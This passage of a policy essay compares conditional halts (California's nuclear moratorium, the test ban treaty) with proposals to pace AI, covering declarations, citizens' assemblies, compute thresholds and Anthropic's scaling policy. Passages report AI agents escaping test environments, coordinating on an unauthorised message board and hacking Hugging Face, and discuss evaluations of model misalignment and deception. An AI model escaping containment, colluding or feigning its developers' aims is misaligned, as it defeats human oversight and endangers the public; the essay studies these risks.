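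Nobody has ever used this procedure. *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, says the commission has never found that anyone has demonstrated a disposal technology or that the federal government has approved one. Federal law required the government to start taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, but the project ran into lawsuits, licensing delays, mismanagement, rising costs and fierce opposition from Nevada. Finland has since built a deep repository for its own spent fuel. That might persuade the commission that the method works, but California law would still require US federal approval.

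The companies under the ban can do little about this. The utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) could pay for research into waste, but it can't approve the result, and the federal government loses nothing if California goes without reactors. PG&E challenged the law in court, and in 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld it. The Court ruled that safety was a federal matter but that a state could refuse plants on economic grounds, since nobody could say what the waste would eventually cost.

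The ban was still in force in late 2026. A bill proposed in February would exempt "advanced" reactors with federally approved designs (BillTrack50, 2026). An older attempt to amend the same sections had died in January (LegiScan, *CA AB305*, 2025). In the spring, opponents celebrated the "defeat" of a third measure, AB 2647 (Sierra Daily News, *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*), but it was revived as an order for a study. The governor had signed it by 30 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026). The Energy Commission must now assess whether new plants could help the state reach zero-carbon electricity by 2045. The deadline for the study is 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' summary, *AB 2647*.

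The state needed a law to order this study because its agencies had been leaving nuclear power out of their models. According to the bill's author, the agencies recognised in 2021 that nuclear power counted as clean energy but left it out because of the moratorium. Dean Ball fears that a ban on superintelligence would cause a similar loss of evidence, though California's law never forbade this kind of desk research.

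It is hard to tell how much effect the ban has had, because American utilities ordered almost no reactors for decades after the late 1970s, even in states without such a law. California's existing nuclear plants were exempt, and Diablo Canyon still supplies just under 9% of the electricity generated in the state. Demand from data centres has recently added to the pressure to lift the ban, but meeting its condition now would change very little if Ralph Cavanagh is right. Cavanagh, who helped negotiate the original agreement to close Diablo Canyon, told Insurance Journal (2026) that no Californian power company had "the slightest interest" in building more nuclear plants.

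The legislature could also repeal the ban by an ordinary vote, without any finding about waste. It hasn't done so in 50 years, which by now is a political choice. The waste condition gives legislators who dislike nuclear power, or would like to avoid the subject, a respectable reason to keep the ban.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its condition must be met before the ban takes effect, not before testing can proceed, so a country that refuses to ratify the treaty keeps testing legal.

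Negotiators wrote the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, where India blocked it. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026) describes how supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote. It passed by 158 to 3, but the vote could not change the treaty's condition for taking effect. Under Article XIV, reproduced in Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on an attached list have ratified it. The list consists of the states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had power or research reactors, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

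The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it. The list was a sensible idea. Britain, China and Russia saw little point in giving up tests if India, Pakistan and Israel could continue, and a list based on reactors included all three without accusing any of them of wanting a bomb. Anyone can check the condition by counting ratifications, but it also gives each of the 44 governments a veto. If each had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, all 44 would ratify only about one time in ten. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed ratification by any 65 states, took effect within five years.

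Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine that are missing:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 | Russia |

Ratifications by states outside the required list do not bring the treaty closer to taking effect. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) reports that Tonga joined in July 2026, which brought the number of parties to 179. Article XIV provides for conferences to speed up entry into force, but the states attending decide by consensus and cannot shorten the list. In a 2025 declaration published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, delegates regretted "the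 absence for many years of any further progress" among the states whose ratification is still needed.

Testing nearly stopped anyway. The figures in the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* add up to 2,048 tests between 1945 and 1996, about 40 a year. The United States carried out 1,032 of them and the Soviet Union 715. There have been fewer than a dozen in the 30 years since. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed the treaty, carried out all the confirmed ones, and the last was North Korea's in September 2017.

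The treaty's entry-into-force rule doesn't explain the halt in testing, and the treaty itself explains only part of it. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before the treaty. But countries that sign a treaty have a duty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the ban, also already runs over 300 monitoring facilities, so a country that tested would probably be caught.

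American law once set a measurable condition for resuming nuclear tests. In 1992 Congress banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India's tests in May 1998 lifted the ban, but the United States has still not tested. It had the most data from past explosions and good computer models, so it stood to lose more from other countries' tests than it would gain from its own.

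That restraint is now less secure. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020, and it has also accused Russia of testing. Both countries deny it. President Trump had already threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis". In remarks published by the Arms Control Association as *The CTBT at 30* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, who campaigns for the treaty, says the seismic data on the Chinese event are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force. It isn't, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. Even if they did, seven other states would still have to ratify it before it took effect.

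The same treaty also requires consensus to loosen its ban. China had wanted to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. Once the treaty is in force, a review conference may consider permitting them underground, but this would require consensus and then an amendment. Any single state could therefore block them if it thought they were a cover for weapons tests.

### Why only one pause ended

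All four conditions could be checked to some degree, so checkability can't explain why the biologists resumed their work while the others are still waiting.

| Case | Who could satisfy the condition | Further vote | Who could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The researchers who had paused | None after Asilomar | No single party |
| Whaling | Scientists for the catch formula, governments for the wider scheme | Three-quarters of members voting | Just over a quarter of those voting |
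| Nuclear power in California | The federal government | None, though the legislature could object | The federal government, by not approving a method |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named governments | None | Any one of the 44 |

The biggest practical difference is probably who could do the work. Curtiss built his weakened bacterium because he and his colleagues wanted to run their experiments, and once he had it, nobody else had to make an extraordinary effort. At least in the 1970s, a Californian power company had just as strong a motive to see the waste problem solved, but the solution depended on people in Washington and Nevada who had no such motive.

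The whaling countries' scientists helped produce the formula, and no single government could block it, but whaling still needed a new vote, in which members could consider everything the formula left out. California's drafters avoided this problem by requiring the legislature to give reasons and act within a deadline. The test ban shows that a veto can block an agreement even when no further vote is needed. The veto is harder to overcome there because the states that must ratify the treaty include enemies who are each waiting for the other.

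Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the biologists had other advantages. Their pause was voluntary and required little sacrifice, and nobody powerful wanted it to last. Opponents of whaling and nuclear power wanted those bans to last, and might have found another obstacle to lifting them if the existing one had been removed.

When the people under a halt can satisfy its condition themselves, they have a strong incentive to do the work, but also to prefer an easy test. At Asilomar the same researchers set the test, took it and marked it, and most people would not trust an AI company to do all three. Medicines regulators divide these jobs. The manufacturer runs the trials because it wants to sell the drug, and an official who gains nothing from the sale decides whether the results are good enough. A halt on AI could copy that arrangement if someone could write the test.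 But the Future of Life Institute also required strong public buy-in, which a developer cannot produce through laboratory work and would presumably pursue through advertising.

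## What governments and publics already agree on about AI

Governments have signed enough declarations about AI, and pollsters have surveyed enough people, to show roughly how much agreement already exists. Governments agree on quite a lot as long as the wording stays general. The publics of different countries may be closer on values than their survey answers suggest, but they may differ more on whom they trust.

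### What 193 states accepted in 2021

In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the closest thing yet to a worldwide agreement on acceptable uses of AI. Most of it concerns broad values such as dignity, fairness and transparency. In a few more concrete lines, the members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, or leave life-and-death decisions to it.

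China also accepted the UNESCO recommendation's limits on social scoring and mass surveillance, and its police went on running the world's largest network of surveillance cameras, many of them linked to face recognition. The recommendation doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government can reply that its cameras are for catching criminals. When the European Union later banned social scoring by law, its legislators had to specify which scores they meant. They banned scores that lead to someone being treated badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what the person did, but left ordinary credit scores legal. UNESCO's members could all agree partly because they never argued over what the limits covered.

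The recommendation is not binding, and nobody can penalise a member that ignores it. Members are supposed to report on their progress, and UNESCO helps governments assess how well their laws and institutions match the text, which dozens have done. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, took no part in the decision because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, but the Trump administration has since announced that the country will leave again at the end of December 2026.

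### The summit declarations

Britain began a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the declaration published there, according to Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*. They agreed that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", according to a UK government press release.

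In Seoul the following May, ministers were more specific. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records their agreement that an AI system could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. This is close to what Sunstein called a particular agreement, and it was easier to reach because existing treaties already ban these weapons.

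About 60 countries signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A year later, in Delhi, the United States and Britain both signed a declaration of voluntary commitments, along with China and more than 80 other countries.

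| Text | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 | Not a member then | Yes |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Call for control of frontier AI, September 2026 | 26 by 25 September | No | No |

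The United States and China have both signed only two AI summit declarations, those from Bletchley and Delhi, which committed them to very little. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed bilaterally that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to verify compliance, but each had its own reasons for wanting human control, and neither had to give up any plans.

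Campaigners have asked for more agreements like that one. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). By early December 2026 governments had not done so. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* names dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and red lines don't suit all of them. A government can forbid a company to release a model that helps people make a virus, but it is much harder to say which model, or which use of it, crosses a line on unemployment.

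### The United Nations in September 2026

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 128 of 194 statements that raised AI at the opening of the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The UN's scientific panel on AI had just given speakers new reason to raise it, describing how agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. The panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre noted in his response for FLI.

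On 21 September a group of leaders brought together by Finland and Norway published a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Many accounts give the number of countries as 22. The list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names, including two Finns and the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) counted 21, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the total at 26 four days after publication. The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Russia.

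The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

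None of this would stop a company from building anything in the meantime. The leaders didn't say who would make the tests mandatory, what should happen to a model that failed, or where the thresholds lie. They also didn't define "human control", a phrase states have argued about for years in the talks on autonomous weapons. Still, an institution that calls a meeting when a system crosses a threshold would be more useful than another statement of values, because someone would have to specify the threshold.

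President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he ruled out any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and promised to encourage the technology instead of restraining it. On 23 September France brought the subject to the Security Council, which held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

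Yet according to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States had also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. The administration seems to object more to a worldwide authority than to agreements with rivals. Two governments can agree to report accidents without accepting each other's view of what AI is for, and either can withdraw if the other cheats.

### What the Moral Machine measured

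Governments often say that moral views on AI differ too much between cultures to allow common rules. The best-known evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a website whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. One group might be larger, younger or richer than the other, or might be crossing against a red light. The researchers collected almost 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories.

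On average, visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers then sorted 130 countries by how similar their answers were and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which included Japan, China and many Muslim countries, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. People in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries, were more inclined to spare women.

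The visitors were volunteers with internet access, disproportionately young, male and educated, so even 40 million choices aren't a reliable measure of what the world thinks. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also pointed out that the website forced people to rank lives. When they added the option of treating both groups equally, most of their participants chose it for characteristics such as age, sex and social status. They tested far fewer people than Awad's team did, but their result suggests that the forced choice created part of the disagreement between cultures. People who disagree about whether the car should kill the grandmother or the child may agree that it shouldn't choose by age.

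Awad and colleagues later asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about classic dilemmas in which one person dies to save five. In every country, people found it more acceptable to divert a runaway trolley towards one person than to push a man in front of it. The share of people who accepted each act varied widely between countries. This is fairly encouraging for a rule on AI, because a rule requires people to agree on which of two things is worse, but not to feel equally strongly about it. But hardly any decisions about AI resemble these dilemmas. The Moral Machine has no questions about who may own a superintelligence, or how much risk a country may impose on its neighbours.

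### Values, facts and trust

Surveys about AI as a whole show larger gaps between countries. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The share who agreed was 83% in China and 80% in Indonesia, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos polls online, and in countries such as China and Indonesia its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population, so the true gap may well be smaller.

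The question also mixes several kinds of disagreement. An Indonesian and a Dutch respondent could want the same things from life and still answer differently, because one has seen AI help a small business and the other has read about AI that wrongly accused people of fraud. That is a disagreement about facts, or at least about experience, and new evidence could shrink it. But if only one of them thinks a machine should never teach a child, however well it teaches, they disagree about values, and better evidence won't help much.

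A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. People who want the same rule may therefore refuse to let the same body apply it. This is a problem for any global condition that the United States and China, as the two leading AI powers, would certify together.

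Question wording is also a problem in polls within the United States. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but each pollster put the question differently. People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about job losses, data centres, chatbots for children or extinction. FLI's own poll similarly combined people who wanted different things.

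A majority for slowing down AI development is useful information for a politician, but it is weak evidence about what condition the public would want met before development resumes. None of these respondents had to say what would change their minds, and few had spent more than a minute on the question.

### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). The assembly would discuss AI at length, represent the diversity of humanity, and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), Landemore had already argued for choosing citizens at random to govern AI.

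In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk agreed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown. The race went on anyway. American companies and officials argue that China will win if they slow down, and Chinese officials have a similar fear about the United States.

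Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only if he expects someone else to. In their version, the stag is a pace of AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing.

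To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that two countries each gain 10 if both slow down, that a country that races gains 4 whatever the other does, and that a country that slows down alone gains nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects 10*p* from slowing down and 4 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above 40%. A country with good enough reason to believe that the other side will keep its word therefore doesn't have to be forced to slow down.

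This is why the two authors ask for assurance rather than a world government. They think assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators inspect their systems with the kind of access an employee has. But companies hire those evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to believe them. A citizens' assembly that owes nothing to the companies or to either government is meant to serve as the credible witness.

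Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on what a country thinks it could win. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10, and racing while the other side slows down is worth 20 unless it ends in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If the chance of disaster is *q*, racing against a rival that slows down is worth (1 − *q*) × 20, which is more than 10 whenever *q* is below 50%. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and assuring a country that its rival will hold back gives it more reason to race. Hendrix quotes Trump, who told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A person who believes this and thinks disaster is unlikely is not in a stag hunt.

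The proposal depends on a factual judgement about risk that the two governments may not share. The stag hunt also fails if a single hunter deserts, a weakness it shares with every unanimity rule.

### How people would choose the members and what they would decide

An online assembly on climate change suggests how a global assembly could choose its members. In 2021 its organisers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local groups recruited several candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose one from each group of candidates so that the assembly matched the world in age, sex and education. The members met online for about eleven weeks and presented a non-binding declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

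If 100 seats were allocated by population, about 18 would go to people from India, 17 to people from China and four to people from the United States. That is fair to individuals, but the American government would be trusting an assembly that was 4% American on what it regards as a matter of national power. The Chinese members might not be free to disagree publicly with their own government, which would make the assembly less credible in Washington.

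In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a broader three-stage plan for the mandate. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft. Groups of people would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, probably convened by the UN, that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

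Landemore chose this order because she fears there may not be time for the last stage. This is awkward because the companies whose pace is in question would collect and summarise the opinions. She admits this, and cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the values of leading AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. She also accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy, but replies that the men who wrote the early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions.

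The final text would be no more enforceable than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Landemore expects governments that defy it to damage their reputations and lose access to joint research or chips. Other states would have to impose those penalties. The penalties would work well against a country that needs foreign chips, but badly against the United States, which designs most of the best chips.

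### The record of earlier assemblies

Ordinary people seem able to handle questions about AI policy. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, and they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus", according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. But the recommendations covered only the county's own offices, so no military interests or large fortunes were at stake.

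Size is less of an obstacle to public deliberation than it used to be. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that deliberative bodies have historically been limited to tens or hundreds of people, and expects AI tools for summarising discussion to raise the number to tens of thousands. Landemore recounts that in 2022 Meta ran small online discussions about bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, but she is less impressed by what such experiments achieved. She advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to try out ways of collecting public input, and writes that it never amounted to anything close to what the company's reach could support.

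Assemblies have had the most influence where a government had promised to act on the result. In Ireland, 99 citizens met in 2016 and 2017 to consider the constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The country had not reached a moral consensus about embryos, and a third of voters still wanted to keep the ban, but the assembly had predicted surprisingly accurately what the public would accept.

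The next attempt was less successful. An assembly on gender equality recommended changing what the Irish constitution says about families and care, but in March 2024 voters rejected the government's two amendments, with 68% and 74% voting against. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so the votes were not a clear test of support for the assembly's proposals. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The members rated his government's response 3.3 out of 10.

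*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the more basic criticism that theorists of deliberation idealise citizens as cool reasoners and suggest that we can have "democracy without politics". The French case supports this. Macron's government faced industries, parties and voters who had not spent months with climate scientists, and the assembly had no way to make them care about its conclusions. A global assembly on AI would leave out the same kinds of people, and its opponents would be far richer.

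### Could an assembly declare that a condition was met?

FLI's statement on superintelligence does not name anyone to judge whether its conditions have been met. A citizens' assembly is one of the few candidates that neither a company nor a government would automatically control, but it would be poorly suited to judging the first condition, that scientists agree superintelligence will be safe. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do and later review whether they acted legitimately, rather than diagnose technical problems. Members could decide, for example, to accept at most a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and leave engineers to estimate the chance for a particular system.

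An assembly seems to fit the second condition, strong public buy-in, better than the first, but it shows what people would think after weeks of study, which most of the public that has to live with the decision hasn't done. Irish voters agreed with their assembly on abortion but not on families and care. A referendum would settle whether the public agrees, and Landemore wants local referendums where possible, but no authority could hold one in every country.

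A small assembly could also give the wrong result by chance. Suppose that 60% of the world's people would approve of superintelligence after deliberation, and that the rule requires two-thirds. A random assembly of 100 would still reach two-thirds about 9% of the time, and would wrongly announce strong buy-in. With 1,000 members, this would almost never happen. An assembly of that size is affordable compared with what companies spend on AI, so sampling error is the easiest of these problems to fix.

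Campaigners behind the Citizens' Track on AI are trying to make citizens' assemblies part of the UN's talks on AI governance. This would give the assemblies a standing that a private project lacks, but it would also expose them to influence from the governments they are meant to be independent of. Before an assembly could be seated, China and the United States would have to agree on its mandate, its voting threshold and a lottery to choose its members. The assembly could only declare a ban on superintelligence ready to end if those governments had already imposed one.

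## Measurable triggers in AI laws, bills and company policies

Legislators and AI companies have written rules for AI without waiting for the world to agree on its uses. These rules depend on measurable triggers: the amount of computing used to train a model, its results in safety tests, or an event such as the opening of a regulator. People who disagree about what AI is for can still agree that a training run passed a certain size. So far, most of these triggers only require a company to take a step, such as publishing a plan or adding a safeguard, before it may continue.

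### Training compute

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can put a model trained with less compute in the same category. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework.

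Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the hardware performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. In 2024 Meta released a version of its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, which it had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

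6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the European line and below the Californian one. By the same formula, the model crossed the European line about a quarter of the way through its training, and it would have needed some 41 trillion tokens to reach California's. The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on later stages, and SB 53 counts those too.

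Some campaigners want to use a compute threshold to halt development. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would keep anyone from training a model above a set compute limit, partly through restrictions built into the chips. They accept that compute is only a proxy for risk, but it is objective, and regulators can apply it before a dangerous system exists. Regulators may have to act fast, though. A cluster of chips performing 10^20 operations a second, a size mentioned in some regulatory proposals, would reach the European threshold in about 28 hours at full efficiency and the Californian one in less than 12 days.

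A fixed compute threshold also becomes a less accurate measure of risk over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that such limits go out of date because better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after about three years and four months a company could match a model that had only just reached California's threshold while staying below Europe's, which is a tenth as high.

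Meanwhile, rising spending pushes ordinary models past compute thresholds. The compute used to train the largest models grew about 1.5 billion-fold in 14 years, or roughly 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest models go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 18 months. A threshold meant for a handful of exceptional systems will soon cover many ordinary ones, and it may still miss a small, efficient model that is dangerous.

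Regulators can move the threshold. The European Commission may do so without the full approval of the European Parliament, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could use broad tests of ability to set the new one. For example, if a model trained with a quarter of the usual compute matches the previous best, the panel could cut the threshold to a quarter of its current level. The threshold stays easy to check, but the experts have to decide which tests count and how large a safety margin to leave. MIRI's draft treaty sets a far lower limit than either of these laws.

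### Tests of what a model can do

An alternative is to test for danger directly. The leading companies rely on such tests, but Al Ramiah and colleagues reject them as the main trigger for a pause because nobody can test for a danger they haven't thought of.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the early versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level to keep the risk acceptable. For instance, testers can check whether a model helps people make biological weapons by giving it to one group with basic scientific training, giving a second group only the internet, and comparing their plans. If the model helps a lot, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft.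 Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not make the model safe.

Test results are often unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company's scaling policy with strengthening its safeguards and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But the policy did not create agreement about how much risk the models posed, especially in biology. People who had hoped testing would make agreement unnecessary still had to agree on how to interpret the results.

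On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it was sure the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz thinks the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself, and complains that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

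The executive's argument is reasonable, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A company seems to keep a trigger it sets for itself only until doing so requires a large sacrifice.

The thresholds have also kept changing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may be justified, because the first thresholds described systems that nobody had yet built. But they make it harder for an outsider to tell whether a model has stayed below a threshold or the threshold has moved. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of the "Risks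 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Legislators have since given such frameworks some legal force. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes its reasons.

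### Pacing and embedded evaluators

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

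Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, just as experiments on bacteria would teach little about human psychology. Now he believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This is Dean Ball's argument about evidence, that researchers had to build something before they could learn from a delay, but Amodei also says when a delay became useful.

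Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

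Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The company wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, including when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They should not own shares in the company. Bank supervisors have a further advantage, because they answer to a government that can close the bank.

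Five days later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assessed whether Anthropic had shown that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The review relied only on the company's internal report because METR had engaged the reviewers before the new arrangement. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

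Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring seem weaker to them than it looked from outside.

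Whether Anthropic passed therefore depends on how much proof the test requires. Anthropic could have continued if independent experts only had to judge the risk to be probably low, but it would have had to stop if the evidence had to rule out misalignment. The evaluators' reassurance is also temporary, because it depends on limits to the models' abilities that the company is working to remove.

METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive private data, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason in a race, but the public has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing what supports them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations,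 and researchers on both sides were uncertain how to read it. A regulator could at least review the evidence in confidence.

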